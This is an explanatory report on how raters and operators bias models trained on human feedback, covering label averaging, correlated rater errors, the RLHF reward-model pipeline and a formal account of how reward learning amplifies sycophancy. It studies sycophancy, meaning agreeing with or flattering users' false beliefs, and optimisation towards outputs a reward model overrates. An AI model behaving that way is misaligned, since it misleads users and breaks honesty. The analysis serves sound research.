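# How human feedback biases machine learning models, and how to detect and measure it during training

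## How human feedback trains a model, and what counts as bias

Human feedback means the judgments people supply to train a model, such as a label on an example, a score for an answer, a choice between two answers, or a correction. A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts these numbers until the model's output fits the data. For many tasks, such as detecting abusive comments or writing helpful replies, no one can write a formula for the right output, so developers ask people to judge.

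Raters, called annotators or labelers in many papers, are the people who label, score or compare examples. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the training, writes the raters' instructions, chooses the data and sometimes edits the model directly. Both influence the finished model. Some of this influence is intended, as when a rater recognises an insult that a word list would miss, but some comes from the raters' own views, habits or working conditions. Telling the two apart requires knowing how a judgment affects the model's parameters and deciding what the model should have learned.

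### One turn of the training loop

Training with human feedback repeats a cycle called the training loop. The model produces output, people respond, an algorithm updates the model's parameters, and the updated model produces new output.

A filter for abusive comments on a news site reads each comment and outputs a number between 0 and 1, higher for more abusive. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) had raters grade 25,500 news comments on a four-point scale, where "toxic" meant rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make people leave a discussion. As the training target for each comment, they used the fraction of raters who chose "toxic" or "very toxic". One comment read "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family." Perspective, a publicly available filter, scored it 0.5. In a control pool of raters who identified as neither African American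 nor LGBTQ, that fraction was 0.8.

Suppose a filter that outputs 0.5 for the comment now trains on that 0.8. A loss function measures the gap between output and target, and the algorithm adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that narrows it. With the most common loss for this kind of task, the push on the filter's raw score is proportional to target minus output, here +0.3. On the next pass, the filter scores the comment a little higher. It also scores similar comments higher, including ones no rater saw, which is the purpose of training a filter. In a second pool of raters, whose members identified as LGBTQ, nobody called the comment toxic. If the same filter trains on their target of 0, the difference is −0.5, and the same algorithm moves the parameters the other way.

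A chat assistant produces text, and there is usually no target number for it to match. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. One possible reply briskly tells the user to practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking it. Another first acknowledges the stress and then suggests a single practice run. Suppose the model writes both and a rater picks the second. That choice, along with many thousands like it, trains a separate reward model to predict which answer people will prefer. Training then shifts the assistant's parameters towards replies that the reward model scores highly, so the next anxious user gets a warmer answer even though no rater wrote a rule about warmth. In the same way, raters who like to hear agreement can teach the assistant sycophancy, a tendency to agree with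 or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy.

Such tight feedback loops between user and model are fairly recent. *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) illustrates the older workflow with a project on protein structures. Machine learning specialists clustered the proteins, biochemists criticised the clusters at a meeting ("these two should not be together"), and the specialists recomputed everything for the next meeting. Fails and Olsen brought the term "interactive machine learning" into human-computer interaction research in 2003 with Crayons, a system that let people with no technical background train an image classifier by painting pixels as foreground or background. Crayons showed a new result after every round of strokes, and users then painted where it was wrong. Amershi and colleagues describe such updates as rapid, incremental and focused on one aspect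 of the model. They add that user and system influence each other so closely that it is hard to separate their effects on the final model.

### Four routes for human input

A label or rating records a person's judgment of a single example, as with the comment filter. In a comparison, a person chooses the best of several outputs. The choice of training examples can also shape a model, even if no one judges an individual case, because a model learns little about situations that never appear in its data. Sometimes a person chooses the examples. In active learning, the algorithm does, typically by selecting the cases where it is most uncertain for a person to label. People can also edit a model directly by changing a weight, removing an input feature or altering the model's internal representation of the data.

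Chen, Bhatt and colleagues (2022), in *Perspectives on Incorporating Expert Feedback into Model Updates*, put this in terms of the standard training problem, which is to find the parameters θ that minimise the total loss over a dataset D:

θ̂ = argmin over θ in Θ of Σ L(x, y; θ), summed over the examples (x, y) in D.

Feedback can change the dataset D, the loss L, or the set Θ of parameter values that training may consider. For example, a public official may believe that a larger population should raise a project's chance of funding. The practitioner can add or remove examples until the data show that pattern. They can also add a penalty to the loss, L′ = L + λR, where R grows as the model breaks the official's rule and λ sets how much the rule matters, or search only among models that obey the rule. In each case, someone other than the official decides how strongly the official's opinion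 affects the model.

The form of the question matters too. Cui, Koppol and colleagues, in *Understanding the Relationship between Interactions and Outcomes in Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning*, survey four types of interaction: showing (the person demonstrates the behaviour), categorizing (the person picks a label from a fixed set), sorting (the person ranks options) and evaluating (the person gives fine-grained feedback or corrections on what the system does). They measure the worth of a question by its information gain, the expected drop in uncertainty about the parameters ω once the answer c arrives:

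information gain = H(ω) − E[H(ω | c)],

where H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. It follows that a choice between two answers can supply at most one bit, and a five-point rating at most about 2.3 bits. A demonstration can carry far more. Cui and colleagues also point to a practical problem with rankings. If a robot offers two equally bad ways to grip an object, the person has trouble choosing and no way to explain how the robot ought to grip it.

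### From comparisons to a reward

A comparison yields only "A over B", while the training algorithm needs a number. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which assigns each answer a score r and assumes

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a 50% preference. Inverting the formula shows that a 60% preference corresponds to a gap of r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. A 90% preference corresponds to a gap of about 2.2. Only the differences between scores matter, because adding the same constant to every score leaves each probability unchanged.

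The reward model learns its scores by minimising −ln sigmoid(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all the comparisons. If 60 of 100 raters pick A, the average loss is lowest when sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)) equals 0.6, so A's score ends up about 0.41 higher than B's. The difference is the same whether all 100 raters would each choose A 60% of the time, or 60 would always choose A and 40 would always choose B. In the second case, the reward model still ranks A above B for everyone, including the 40 who consistently prefer B. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, describe this as implicit averaging, which favours majority preferences over minority ones.

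Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) builds on this reward model. Its ancestors trained game-playing and control systems: in TAMER people scored an agent's actions, and in 2017 Christiano and colleagues had people choose between clips of agents playing Atari games. The version for language models that Lambert treats as canonical comes from InstructGPT, which OpenAI published in 2022, and it has three stages:

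1. Instruction tuning. A model that has so far only learned to continue text trains on roughly 10,000 examples of questions with good answers, mostly written by people.
2. Reward modelling. Raters compare answers to a large set of prompts (33,000 for InstructGPT), and the reward model learns to predict their choices.
3. Reinforcement learning. The assistant answers a further set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores the answers, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

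In the third stage, the algorithm maximises the expected reward minus a penalty, β × D_KL(π ‖ π_ref). The KL divergence D_KL measures how far the current model π has moved from its starting point π_ref, and the operator sets β. A small β lets the model move further towards outputs that the reward model scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake.

Developers now go well beyond these three stages, and RLHF is one part of what they call post-training. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the assistant directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics, so no rater judges the output at that stage. Many of the instruction examples now come from other language models, so the raters who shaped those models may still have some indirect influence on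 the new one.

### Training, validation and test data

Developers usually split their data into three parts before training starts. The model learns from the training data. The operator uses the validation data to choose settings, such as β or when to stop training. The test data are not used for training or for choosing settings, so the operator can use them at the end to estimate how the model will do on new cases. Held-out accuracy is the share of correct answers on data kept out of training.

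Generalisation is how well a model performs on cases it did not train on. Cui and colleagues use the word more narrowly, only for new data that differ significantly from the training data, as when a warehouse robot has to handle products outside its catalogue. They call success on new data of the same kind "testing performance". This report uses the broader meaning from here on, but the distinction matters because a comment filter can do well on next week's comments from the same site and badly on another site.

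When held-out accuracy is measured, a prediction usually counts as correct if it matches the label, and the same people often label both the training and test data.

### Four senses of "bias"

*Bias in Machine Learning* (2020) observes that the field's established technical meaning of "bias" differs, at least on the surface, from its meaning in news reports, and that authors do not always say which they mean. Four senses of the word are relevant to human feedback.

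In statistics, bias is systematic error, measured as the average estimate minus the true value. If a pool of raters scores toxicity 0.1 higher on average than the population the filter serves, hiring more raters from that pool will reduce the random scatter but not the 0.1 bias. Statisticians sometimes accept a little bias because a slightly biased estimator can vary much less on small samples.

*Why we need biased AI* (2022) defines inductive bias as the priors or assumptions that let an algorithm build a general model from limited training data. A learner needs this bias to generalise, because infinitely many rules fit any finite set of labelled comments. Without a preference among those rules, it would have no basis for predicting the label of a new comment.

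*AI Fairness in Practice* (2024) defines cognitive bias as a person's systematic deviation from a norm of rationality in thinking or judgment. Habits that aren't irrational can have similar effects on a model. Amershi and colleagues report experiments by Knox and Stone in which people who trained a simulated agent gave more positive rewards than negative ones. Many of the agents then learned to avoid the goal. Reaching the goal ends the task, so an agent that adds up reward over the long run collects more by staying away from the goal and continuing to receive small positive rewards.

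Finally, "bias" can mean unfair treatment of a group, as it usually does in "racial bias" or "gender bias". Goyal and colleagues cite earlier findings that Perspective was more likely to give high toxicity scores to comments in African American English than to other comments.

Avoiding bias in one sense can mean introducing it in another. Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, imagine a healthcare allocation system whose developers deliberately train it on data that depart from present-day statistics. They introduce this statistical bias to avoid the moral bias of preserving an unjust status quo.

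### When influence counts as bias

Danks and London define bias as deviation from a standard. Waters and Honenberger (2025), in *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, object that this is too broad, since it would make every crime a "bias" against the standard of legal behaviour. They prefer the philosopher Kelly's definition, that bias violates a standard of symmetry that matters in the context. This works well for a loaded coin, but it is not always obvious which symmetry a chat assistant should respect. Fazelpour and Danks (2021), in *Algorithmic bias*, use a simpler definition, systematic deviation from some norm or standard.

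This report adapts their definition, narrowing the cause to feedback. Influence is any change in a model, good or bad, that results from who gave the feedback or how the operator collected it. Bias is influence that systematically pushes the model away from a stated reference standard, such as established facts, the judgments of an expert panel or the views of a sample of the people the model serves. By this definition, neither a rater's occasional mistake nor a lasting change that brings the model closer to the standard is bias.

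Researchers can measure the influence of feedback without settling on a standard by training copies of a model that differ only in the feedback and comparing the results. Ali and colleagues did this with 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, fine-tuning separate models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. Across measures of toxicity and emotional awareness, models trained on feedback from liberal, White and female raters scored 5.0, 4.7 and 3.4 percentage points better than those trained on feedback from conservative, Black and male raters, respectively. The operator's choices also affected the results. Keeping every rating, including disagreements, reduced toxicity about 53% more than taking a majority vote.

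The differences between these models count as influence. Calling one of them "ahead" means judging it by the evaluation's standard for an emotionally aware reply. That standard is open to dispute, because Black participants in the same study rated replies 44% higher on emotional awareness than White participants did. Agreement within each group was also modest (Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, ran from 0.33 to 0.44 on toxicity), and a group's average is a poor guide to any one member's ratings.

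Goyal and colleagues' filters show how much the verdict on a model can depend on the standard used to judge it. They trained three models on the same comments, each with labels from a different pool of raters, and tested all three on three sets of comments labelled by other people. The scores below are AUC values, which give the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen toxic comment above a randomly chosen harmless one.

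| Test set | Control raters' model | LGBTQ raters' model | African American raters' model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic comments | 0.973 | 0.987 | 0.972 |
| HateCheck | 0.746 | 0.792 | 0.709 |
| Civil Comments | 0.903 | 0.869 | 0.914 |

The model trained on the LGBTQ raters' labels ranks first on two test sets, including HateCheck, and last on the third, Civil Comments. An operator who tested only on HateCheck would conclude that these raters had improved the filter, while one who tested only on Civil Comments would conclude that they had made it worse. The test sets contain different comments as well as different labels, so the change in ranking may not be due to the labels alone.

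The comment about fear for gay family members avoids that difficulty. Suppose a filter gives it a toxicity score of 0.8 and gives similarly high scores to similar comments that LGBTQ raters consider harmless. If the reference standard is the control pool, and raters in that pool also consider those comments toxic, the filter is accurate. If the standard is the judgment of LGBTQ raters, the filter is biased and will hide comments that sympathise with LGBTQ people. The filter's scores are the same in both cases, so retesting it can't show which pool should be the standard.

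## How raters and their instructions shape the labels

The control pool's 0.8 for the comment about gay family members and the LGBTQ pool's 0 are both averages over several people. Operators average ratings because they expect individual quirks to cancel out. Some do and some don't. To see which, write one person's rating of one item as a sum:

rating = q + b + c + e

Here q is the item's quality, the score it deserves under the reference standard. The term b is the rater's stable tendency to score above or below that standard. The term c is a shift shared by every rater in the pool, perhaps because they all read the same instructions. The term e is the remaining noise, including the inconsistency of a rater who would score the same item differently on another day.

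### What averaging removes

When the errors of n raters are independent and each has variance s², their average has variance s²/n. Averaging a hundred raters therefore cuts the typical random error to a tenth of one rater's. The raters' individual leanings average out only to the mean leaning of the group they come from. Averaging more ratings doesn't reduce the shift c at all.

Often the errors aren't independent. Raters who grew up in the same place, or who learned the task from the same firm, may err in the same direction. Let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two raters. The variance of the sum of n ratings then contains n terms of s², one for each rater, and n(n − 1) terms of ρs², one for each ordered pair of raters. Dividing by n² gives

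variance of the mean = s²[1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n.

With n = 100 and ρ = 0.1, the bracket equals 10.9, so the hundred ratings are equivalent to 100/10.9, or about nine, independent ones. Hiring more people from the same pool barely helps, because the variance can't fall below ρs². Even ten thousand such ratings are equivalent to just under ten independent ones.

The same habit can shift an average rating by a fixed amount or make it less certain by correlating raters' errors, depending on whether all the raters share it. Suppose a labelling firm trains its staff to score half a point too harshly. If an operator buys every rating from that firm, the half point is part of the shared shift c, and checking whether the raters agree won't reveal it. If the operator spreads the work over ten firms with different habits, the half point appears as correlation among that firm's raters, and the other firms'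 habits may offset it.

Asking raters to choose between two answers removes the error caused by a rater's general harshness, because a harsh rater is harsh on both. It doesn't remove a rater's preference for longer or warmer answers, and a reward model can learn that preference.

### Raters' beliefs and backgrounds

Some of the best-known evidence for stable leanings comes from toxicity labels. For *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), 641 people in the United States rated how offensive and how racist 15 social media posts were, then filled in questionnaires about their beliefs. Five posts were hostile to Black people, five were in African American English, and five merely contained swearing. Raters' average racism ratings for the anti-Black posts correlated at −0.57 with their own scores on a scale of racist beliefs, and at +0.53 with the belief that hate speech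 harms its targets. Squaring the −0.57 shows that the racist-beliefs scale alone statistically accounts for about a third of the variation between raters on those posts.

The raters' own race mattered much less. Black participants rated the anti-Black posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness on average, and white participants rated them 3.59. The two groups' racism ratings did not differ significantly.

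The direction of raters' leanings also depended on the material. Conservative participants rated the anti-Black posts as less racist than liberal participants did. In a second study, set up more like an ordinary labelling project, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six raters per post. Conservative raters in that study scored posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist, a link that was barely detectable in the 15-post study, where the correlation was below 0.1. A single number b is therefore too simple, since a rater can be lenient on one kind of post and strict on another. Subtracting each rater's average score to correct for harshness would leave such a leaning in place.

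Sap and colleagues also compared the ratings of the 571 posts with scores from Perspective, the public toxicity filter. On anti-Black posts, Perspective's scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of raters who scored high on the racist-beliefs scale and at 0.17 with those of raters who scored low. The difference just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056), and they describe the comparison as a pilot. The stronger correlation also doesn't show that the people who labelled Perspective's training data held racist beliefs.

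In *NLPositionality*, Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023) asked whose judgments existing datasets match. They posted 600 items from two datasets on LabintheWild, a site where volunteers take part in experiments to learn about themselves, and collected 16,299 ratings from 1,096 people in 87 countries. For each group of people, they averaged the ratings of every item and correlated those averages with the dataset's own labels.

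One of the datasets, Social Chemistry, records how acceptable people find everyday actions. Its labels correlated at 0.76 with the ratings of people who had lived longest in English-speaking countries, but only 0.45 with those of people from Latin America. For DynaHate, a hate speech dataset, the correlations were 0.70 for native English speakers and 0.46 for everyone else. GPT-4's ratings of the Social Chemistry items showed a similar gap, correlating at 0.74 with ratings from English-speaking countries and 0.47 with those from Latin America.

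The number of ratings from each group may partly explain this ranking. People from English-speaking countries supplied about 8,300 ratings of the 300 Social Chemistry items, while Latin Americans supplied 281. That is less than one rating per item, so the Latin American average was often one person's opinion, and noisy averages correlate less strongly. The number of ratings can't be the whole explanation, though, because the Baltic countries had a correlation of 0.73 with only 140 ratings.

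Both studies are several years old, and neither trained a model on different groups' ratings. Ali and colleagues did, but they sorted raters into broad groups, which may understate the effect of beliefs. In Sap and colleagues' data, raters' beliefs predicted their labels of anti-Black posts far better than their race did, and a sample balanced by race and gender can still overrepresent some beliefs.

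### Knowing that an AI is learning

People who rate answers for an AI company know that a model will learn from their choices. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, tested whether knowing this changes how people behave. They used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer, with both getting nothing if it is rejected.

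Each participant responded to 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10. The researchers told 110 participants that their choices would train an AI they would meet in a later session, and displayed a webcam icon as a reminder. The other 103 were not told about training. Participants who thought they were training an AI rejected more of the unfair offers ($3 or less), while both groups treated fair offers alike. The bonus was small, at 5% of one randomly chosen round, or at most 30 cents. A second experiment found the same behaviour in people who expected never to meet the AI they trained.

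Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, confirmed the effect across five experiments. They also found that participants who had trained an AI kept up the habit of rejecting unfair offers when they played again, even though they knew no AI would learn from their choices.

In *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, Washington University in St. Louis' summary of the research, Kool cautions that participants may not have been thinking about the AI's future behaviour and may simply have followed a natural tendency to reject offers that seemed unfair. *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) reports three later experiments that fit this explanation. Some participants were training an AI that would respond to their own proposals in a later session. Accepting low offers would have earned them money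 and taught the AI to accept low offers from them, but they still rejected unfair offers.

An effect like this belongs in c in the sum at the start of this section. Every rater on a commercial project knows the purpose of the work, so comparing raters with one another can't reveal it. Treiman and colleagues could detect it only because they had a control group that didn't know. The habit they found also makes it less informative to tell the same raters that training has ended and see whether their answers change.

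The shift is a bias if the AI is supposed to predict how people bargain, but it may make the AI's proposals fairer if the AI is supposed to propose fair splits. The size of the equivalent shift when people rate text is an open question.

### Working conditions and the rater-state hypothesis

Raters also work under pressures that laboratory experiments leave out. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports a survey of 160 data workers in the United States, whose median pay was $15 an hour. More than half of those who had a time estimate for each task felt it was often too short to do the task accurately, and 87% of all respondents said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. AWU-CWA is a union and TechEquity an advocacy group, so both have an interest in the findings, and 160 respondents can't represent the whole workforce.

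Hurry and poor training would make ratings noisier. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that strain could also push ratings in one direction. They define a rater's state as the person's current emotions, attention and self-regulation, as opposed to lasting beliefs. They hypothesise that raters under sustained strain come to favour answers that acknowledge feelings at once, validate them without conditions, mirror the user's emotion and put off giving advice. They call this pattern "survival level emotional authenticity". If they are right, a strained rater in Lambert's example of a user panicking about a presentation would be more likely to pick the reply that begins by addressing the user's stress.

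Their model starts from the Bradley-Terry formula and lets the scores depend on the rater's state s:

P(A preferred to B in state s) = sigmoid(r(A | s) − r(B | s)).

The reward model never sees s. It learns from the average over whatever states the raters were in. Suppose that raters prefer A with probability p₀ in ordinary conditions and p₀ + δ under strain, and that a fraction f of the comparisons come from strained raters. The reward model then learns from

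p̄ = (1 − f)p₀ + f(p₀ + δ) = p₀ + fδ.

The size of δ depends on the prompt. It should be near zero for a request to convert units and larger for a message about a bereavement.

Correlation between raters reduces the effective number of independent raters, by the same factor as in the variance formula, but does not change the mean shift fδ. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider 1,000 raters in clusters of 200 who share an employer and working conditions, with f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15. As ρ within each cluster rises from 0 to 0.1 and then to 0.2, the effective number falls from 1,000 to 48 and then to 25, while the mean shift stays at 0.03.

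A reward model that fits the shifted preferences exactly changes the gap between the two answers' scores by

Δr = ln(p̄ / (1 − p̄)) − ln(p₀ / (1 − p₀)).

Moving from 50% to 53% gives a Δr of about 0.12. In an idealised reinforcement learning stage, this multiplies the odds of A over B by exp(Δr/β), where β is the strength of the KL penalty.

All of these numbers are illustrations. Nobody has directly measured ρ among the raters who compare answers for RLHF, and the hypothesis itself is still untested. The public evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, where workers view violent and abusive material. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest two ways in which strain could reach preference data. Workers might rotate between safety labelling and comparing answers, or the comparisons might themselves involve prompts about abuse, self-harm or other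 crises. They make five predictions:

1. The longer raters have been exposed to distressing content, the more they prefer unconditionally validating answers.
2. In an affected model, the comforting pattern is strongest on prompts about trauma or loneliness and weakest on neutral requests for information.
3. Models whose raters worked under different conditions differ most on emotionally charged prompts and resemble one another on neutral ones.
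4. On prompts from distressed users, affected models validate more, relative to how often they redirect the user to coping strategies or practical help.
5. On borderline prompts, such as expressions of suicidal thoughts, affected models lean towards supportive engagement and away from formulaic refusals.

Only the first prediction concerns the raters themselves, and testing it requires records that AI companies keep private. The other four concern the output of finished models, where a comforting style could have other causes, such as a company wanting a comforting assistant or training data that contains many supportive conversations. The pilot study that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk outline would use three versions of an openly available model to check whether their measures of the style are reliable. They say the study could not show that raters' states caused anything.

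The direction of the effect is perhaps the most speculative part. Strain plausibly changes judgments, but a rater with too little time for each task might just as easily come to prefer short answers, or ones that look correct at a glance. Records of individual raters' choices over a shift would help settle this. A drift that persisted after allowing for changes in topic, model version and instructions would support the idea that strain changes judgments, and stable choices would count against it.

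### Bias that starts in the instructions

Everyone on a labelling project usually reads the same instructions, so the operator is an obvious source of shared shifts. Sap and colleagues deliberately asked raters for their own perceptions of toxicity. Many earlier hate speech projects instead gave raters a detailed definition, which Sap and colleagues point out could reduce the variation in their labels. When it does, the labels depend less on each rater's beliefs and more on the definition, and any fault in the definition becomes part of c.

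Sample questions in instructions can have unintended effects on what workers write. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied 14 datasets used to test language understanding. Workers wrote the questions for these datasets from instructions that contained about eight sample questions on average. Parmar and colleagues found the most common wording in each set of samples and counted how often it appeared in the workers' questions. On average, about 73% of the samples and about 61% of the workers' questions used that wording. The table gives figures for five of the datasets.

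| Dataset | Dominant wording | Share of sample questions | Share of test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MC-TACO (event duration) | "How long…" | 100% | 87.6% |
| DROP | "How many yards…" and similar | 70% | 62.5% |
| PIQA | "How do…" or "How can…" | 66.7% | 42.9% |
| QASC | "What is…" and similar | 57.1% | 47% |
| Quoref | "What is the name…" and similar | 36.4% | 60% |

Parmar and colleagues collected new questions for MC-TACO and Quoref using instructions without samples, and the dominant wording became much rarer. The samples had therefore caused at least part of the pattern, though questions about duration might naturally begin with "how long" whatever the instructions contain. In Quoref and four other datasets, workers used the dominant wording even more often than it appeared in the samples.

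The habit also affected the models. When the smaller models in the study trained only on questions with the dominant wording, they averaged an F1 score (a measure of overlap with the correct answer) of 55.9 on test questions with that wording and 42.2 on the rest. The gap was widest on DROP, at 75.7 against 31.8. A model trained on the full DROP dataset scored 78.9 on the questions without the dominant wording, so those questions weren't inherently harder. Larger models showed smaller gaps. On average, 62% of the test questions also used the dominant wording, so an overall test score would hide much of the weakness.

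These workers wrote examples, and raters who judge finished answers might copy less from the instructions. But rating guidelines also use examples, and if the sample "good" answers all happen to be long, raters could learn to reward length.

Other instructions are meant to influence the labels. In 2025, Business Insider's *Inside Grok's war on woke* described guidance that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gave to the "tutors" who rate and write material for its chatbot, Grok. The report drew on internal documents and conversations with seven current and former employees. In one training document, xAI told tutors to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture", and called wokeness "a breeding ground for bias". Sample prompts included a question about whether it is possible to be racist against white people. Built In's *Everything You Need to Know About xAI, the Company Behind Grok*, summarising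 this reporting, adds that xAI told reviewers to challenge Grok's answers on feminism, socialism and other progressive topics.

If tutors follow such guidance, the labels depend less on their own politics and more on the company's. The published reporting doesn't establish how much the guidance changed Grok. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, most of the rightward changes the newspaper examined came from edits to the system prompt, the text an operator places before every conversation. Those changes therefore aren't evidence of how the tutors' ratings affected Grok.

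An operator can also use instructions to counter a bias that raters share. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that OpenAI's contractors check that ChatGPT's answers are not too sycophantic. If people enjoy flattery, telling raters to mark it down should bring the labels closer to accuracy. Critics of xAI's guidance would say that it moves labels away from accuracy, while the company presents it as a correction.

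### Raters who answer with AI

Some raters use a chatbot to do their work. For a September 2026 article on the news site 404 Media, Cox spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects and obtained internal documents, one of which indicates that these projects can involve more than ten thousand people. All three said the rules forbid reviewers to use AI, and two said people had lost their jobs for doing so. One said this happened "all the time". Another contractor admitted to using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work. Mercor, which supplies some of the contractors, told Cox that it removes anyone it confirms has used AI for a task.

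Enforcement relies on human judgment. According to an internal document, the contractors who check other people's work should not use AI-detection software, because it is unreliable, and should judge the overall pattern instead of a single clue. They look for repetitive wording, heavy use of dashes and suspiciously fast work. These signs mostly help with written feedback, because a bare choice between two answers has no wording or punctuation to inspect and leaves little to check except its speed. Cox's sources can't establish how many people use AI undetected, so the share of AI-made ratings is unknown.

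Even a modest share could matter, because raters who consult the same chatbot pick up the same leaning. (This is different from an operator showing raters an AI suggestion that sways their own judgment.) Suppose people split evenly between a long answer and a short one, while a popular chatbot picks the long one 80% of the time. If a fifth of the raters secretly use that chatbot, the long answer's share becomes 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.56, which is Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's formula with f = 0.2 and δ = 0.3. Adding more raters with the same habits would not bring the share back to 50%. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make a similar point about models that developers openly use as judges, which could pass a style on to a new model without any human rater in between.

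A fourth contractor, who has helped train models for several companies, told Cox about choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst. Random choices shift the results of comparisons, and averaging over more raters doesn't remove the shift. If 90% of careful raters prefer A and a tenth of all raters click at random, A's expected share is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86, however many people take part. A still wins, but the gap between the two answers' scores in the reward model shrinks from about 2.2 to 1.8. If that tenth always picked the answer they thought worse, A's share would fall to 0.82 and the gap to about 1.5.

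The contractor doubted that this made much difference with hundreds of other people rating, which is about right for one person acting alone. A single saboteur among 100 raters would lower A's share from 90% to 89.2%. But raters who agreed in advance to favour the same kind of answer could deliberately create a shared shift, which honest raters would dilute but not remove.

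## How reward learning turns a slight preference into a strong behaviour

If raters choose one kind of answer 60% of the time, a model trained on their choices may give that kind of answer more than 60% of the time. This is amplification, where a preference is stronger in the model than in the feedback it learned from. The best-studied example is sycophancy, and researchers now have a fairly complete mathematical account of how training on raters' choices can strengthen it.

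### Raters' slight preference for agreement

Suppose a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and adds that they think it can but aren't sure. An assistant can agree or explain that muscle can't turn into fat. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) examined how raters chose between answers in about 15,000 comparisons released by the AI company Anthropic. A language model described how the two answers in each pair differed, for example in truthfulness, friendliness or how well they matched the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted a statistical model that predicted the rater's choice from those differences.

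Matching the user's beliefs was among the strongest predictors of which answer people preferred, even after controlling for truthfulness and the other features. But the effect was small, since no feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. The study was also correlational, so the agreeing answers may have been better in ways the features didn't capture.

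Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, suggest two reasons why raters might lean this way. A rater may like an answer that supports the user or spares them embarrassment, without sharing the user's belief. Or the rater may share the misconception and pick the answer that looks correct. The second reason should matter most when people rate answers to their own prompts, so Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but don't test, that such ratings produce more sycophantic models than ratings from independent people.

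Raters may favour answers that agree with the user, whether the user is conservative or progressive. An operator who balances a dataset between the two sides could therefore still teach the model to agree with everybody.

### From a preference to a reward gap

The reward model has to turn these choices into scores. According to Shapira and colleagues, the comparisons that matter are mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it. Let P be the share of raters who prefer the agreeing answer in such a pair. The bias statistic B is the average log-odds over all mixed pairs:

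B = average of ln(P / (1 − P)).

If the raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and the reward model learns from unlimited data, agreeing answers score B higher than corrections on average. If raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time in every mixed pair, B is again ln 1.5, or about 0.41.

Real preferences don't fit the formula perfectly, but a large enough leaning towards agreement still produces a reward gap in its favour. Suppose the true and predicted probabilities in mixed pairs all lie between δ and 1 − δ, and differ by ε on average. Shapira and colleagues prove that the reward gap is at least B − ε/(δ(1 − δ)), where B is the leaning. With δ = 0.1 and an average error of two percentage points, the subtracted term is 0.02/0.09, or about 0.22. A leaning of 0.41 would therefore give a gap of at least 0.18 in favour of agreement.

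### How optimisation reweights the answers

The reinforcement learning stage balances expected reward against the KL penalty, whose strength is β. The penalty keeps the assistant close to the base model, which here means the assistant as it was before this stage. Let k = 1/β be the optimisation pressure. Shapira and colleagues write this quantity as β. A larger k means a weaker penalty and a stronger push towards high rewards.

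Let π₀(y) be the probability that the base model gives answer y to a particular prompt. If training could set every answer's probability freely, the best choice would be

π(y) = π₀(y) × e^(k r(y)) / Z,

where r(y) is the answer's reward and Z, the average of e^(k r) over the base model's answers, makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the optimum because, for any other distribution, the objective falls short of its maximum by β times the KL divergence between that distribution and π. Training in this idealised form invents no new answers. It takes the ones the base model could already give and multiplies the probability of each by a weight that grows exponentially with its reward.

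The effect on any behaviour follows in two steps. Let g(y) measure the behaviour, for example 1 if the answer agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. The new average of g is the old average of g × e^(k r), divided by Z. Subtracting the old average of g gives the covariance theorem:

change in average g = Cov(g, e^(k r)) / Z.

The covariance is taken over the base model's answers to the prompt. It is positive, and a behaviour such as agreement therefore becomes more common, exactly when answers that show the behaviour tend to have larger weights than those that don't.

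With only two groups of answers, the theorem becomes simpler. Let p be the base model's rate of agreement, m₁ the average weight of its agreeing answers and m₀ the average weight of the rest. Then

change in agreement = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z, with Z = p m₁ + (1 − p) m₀.

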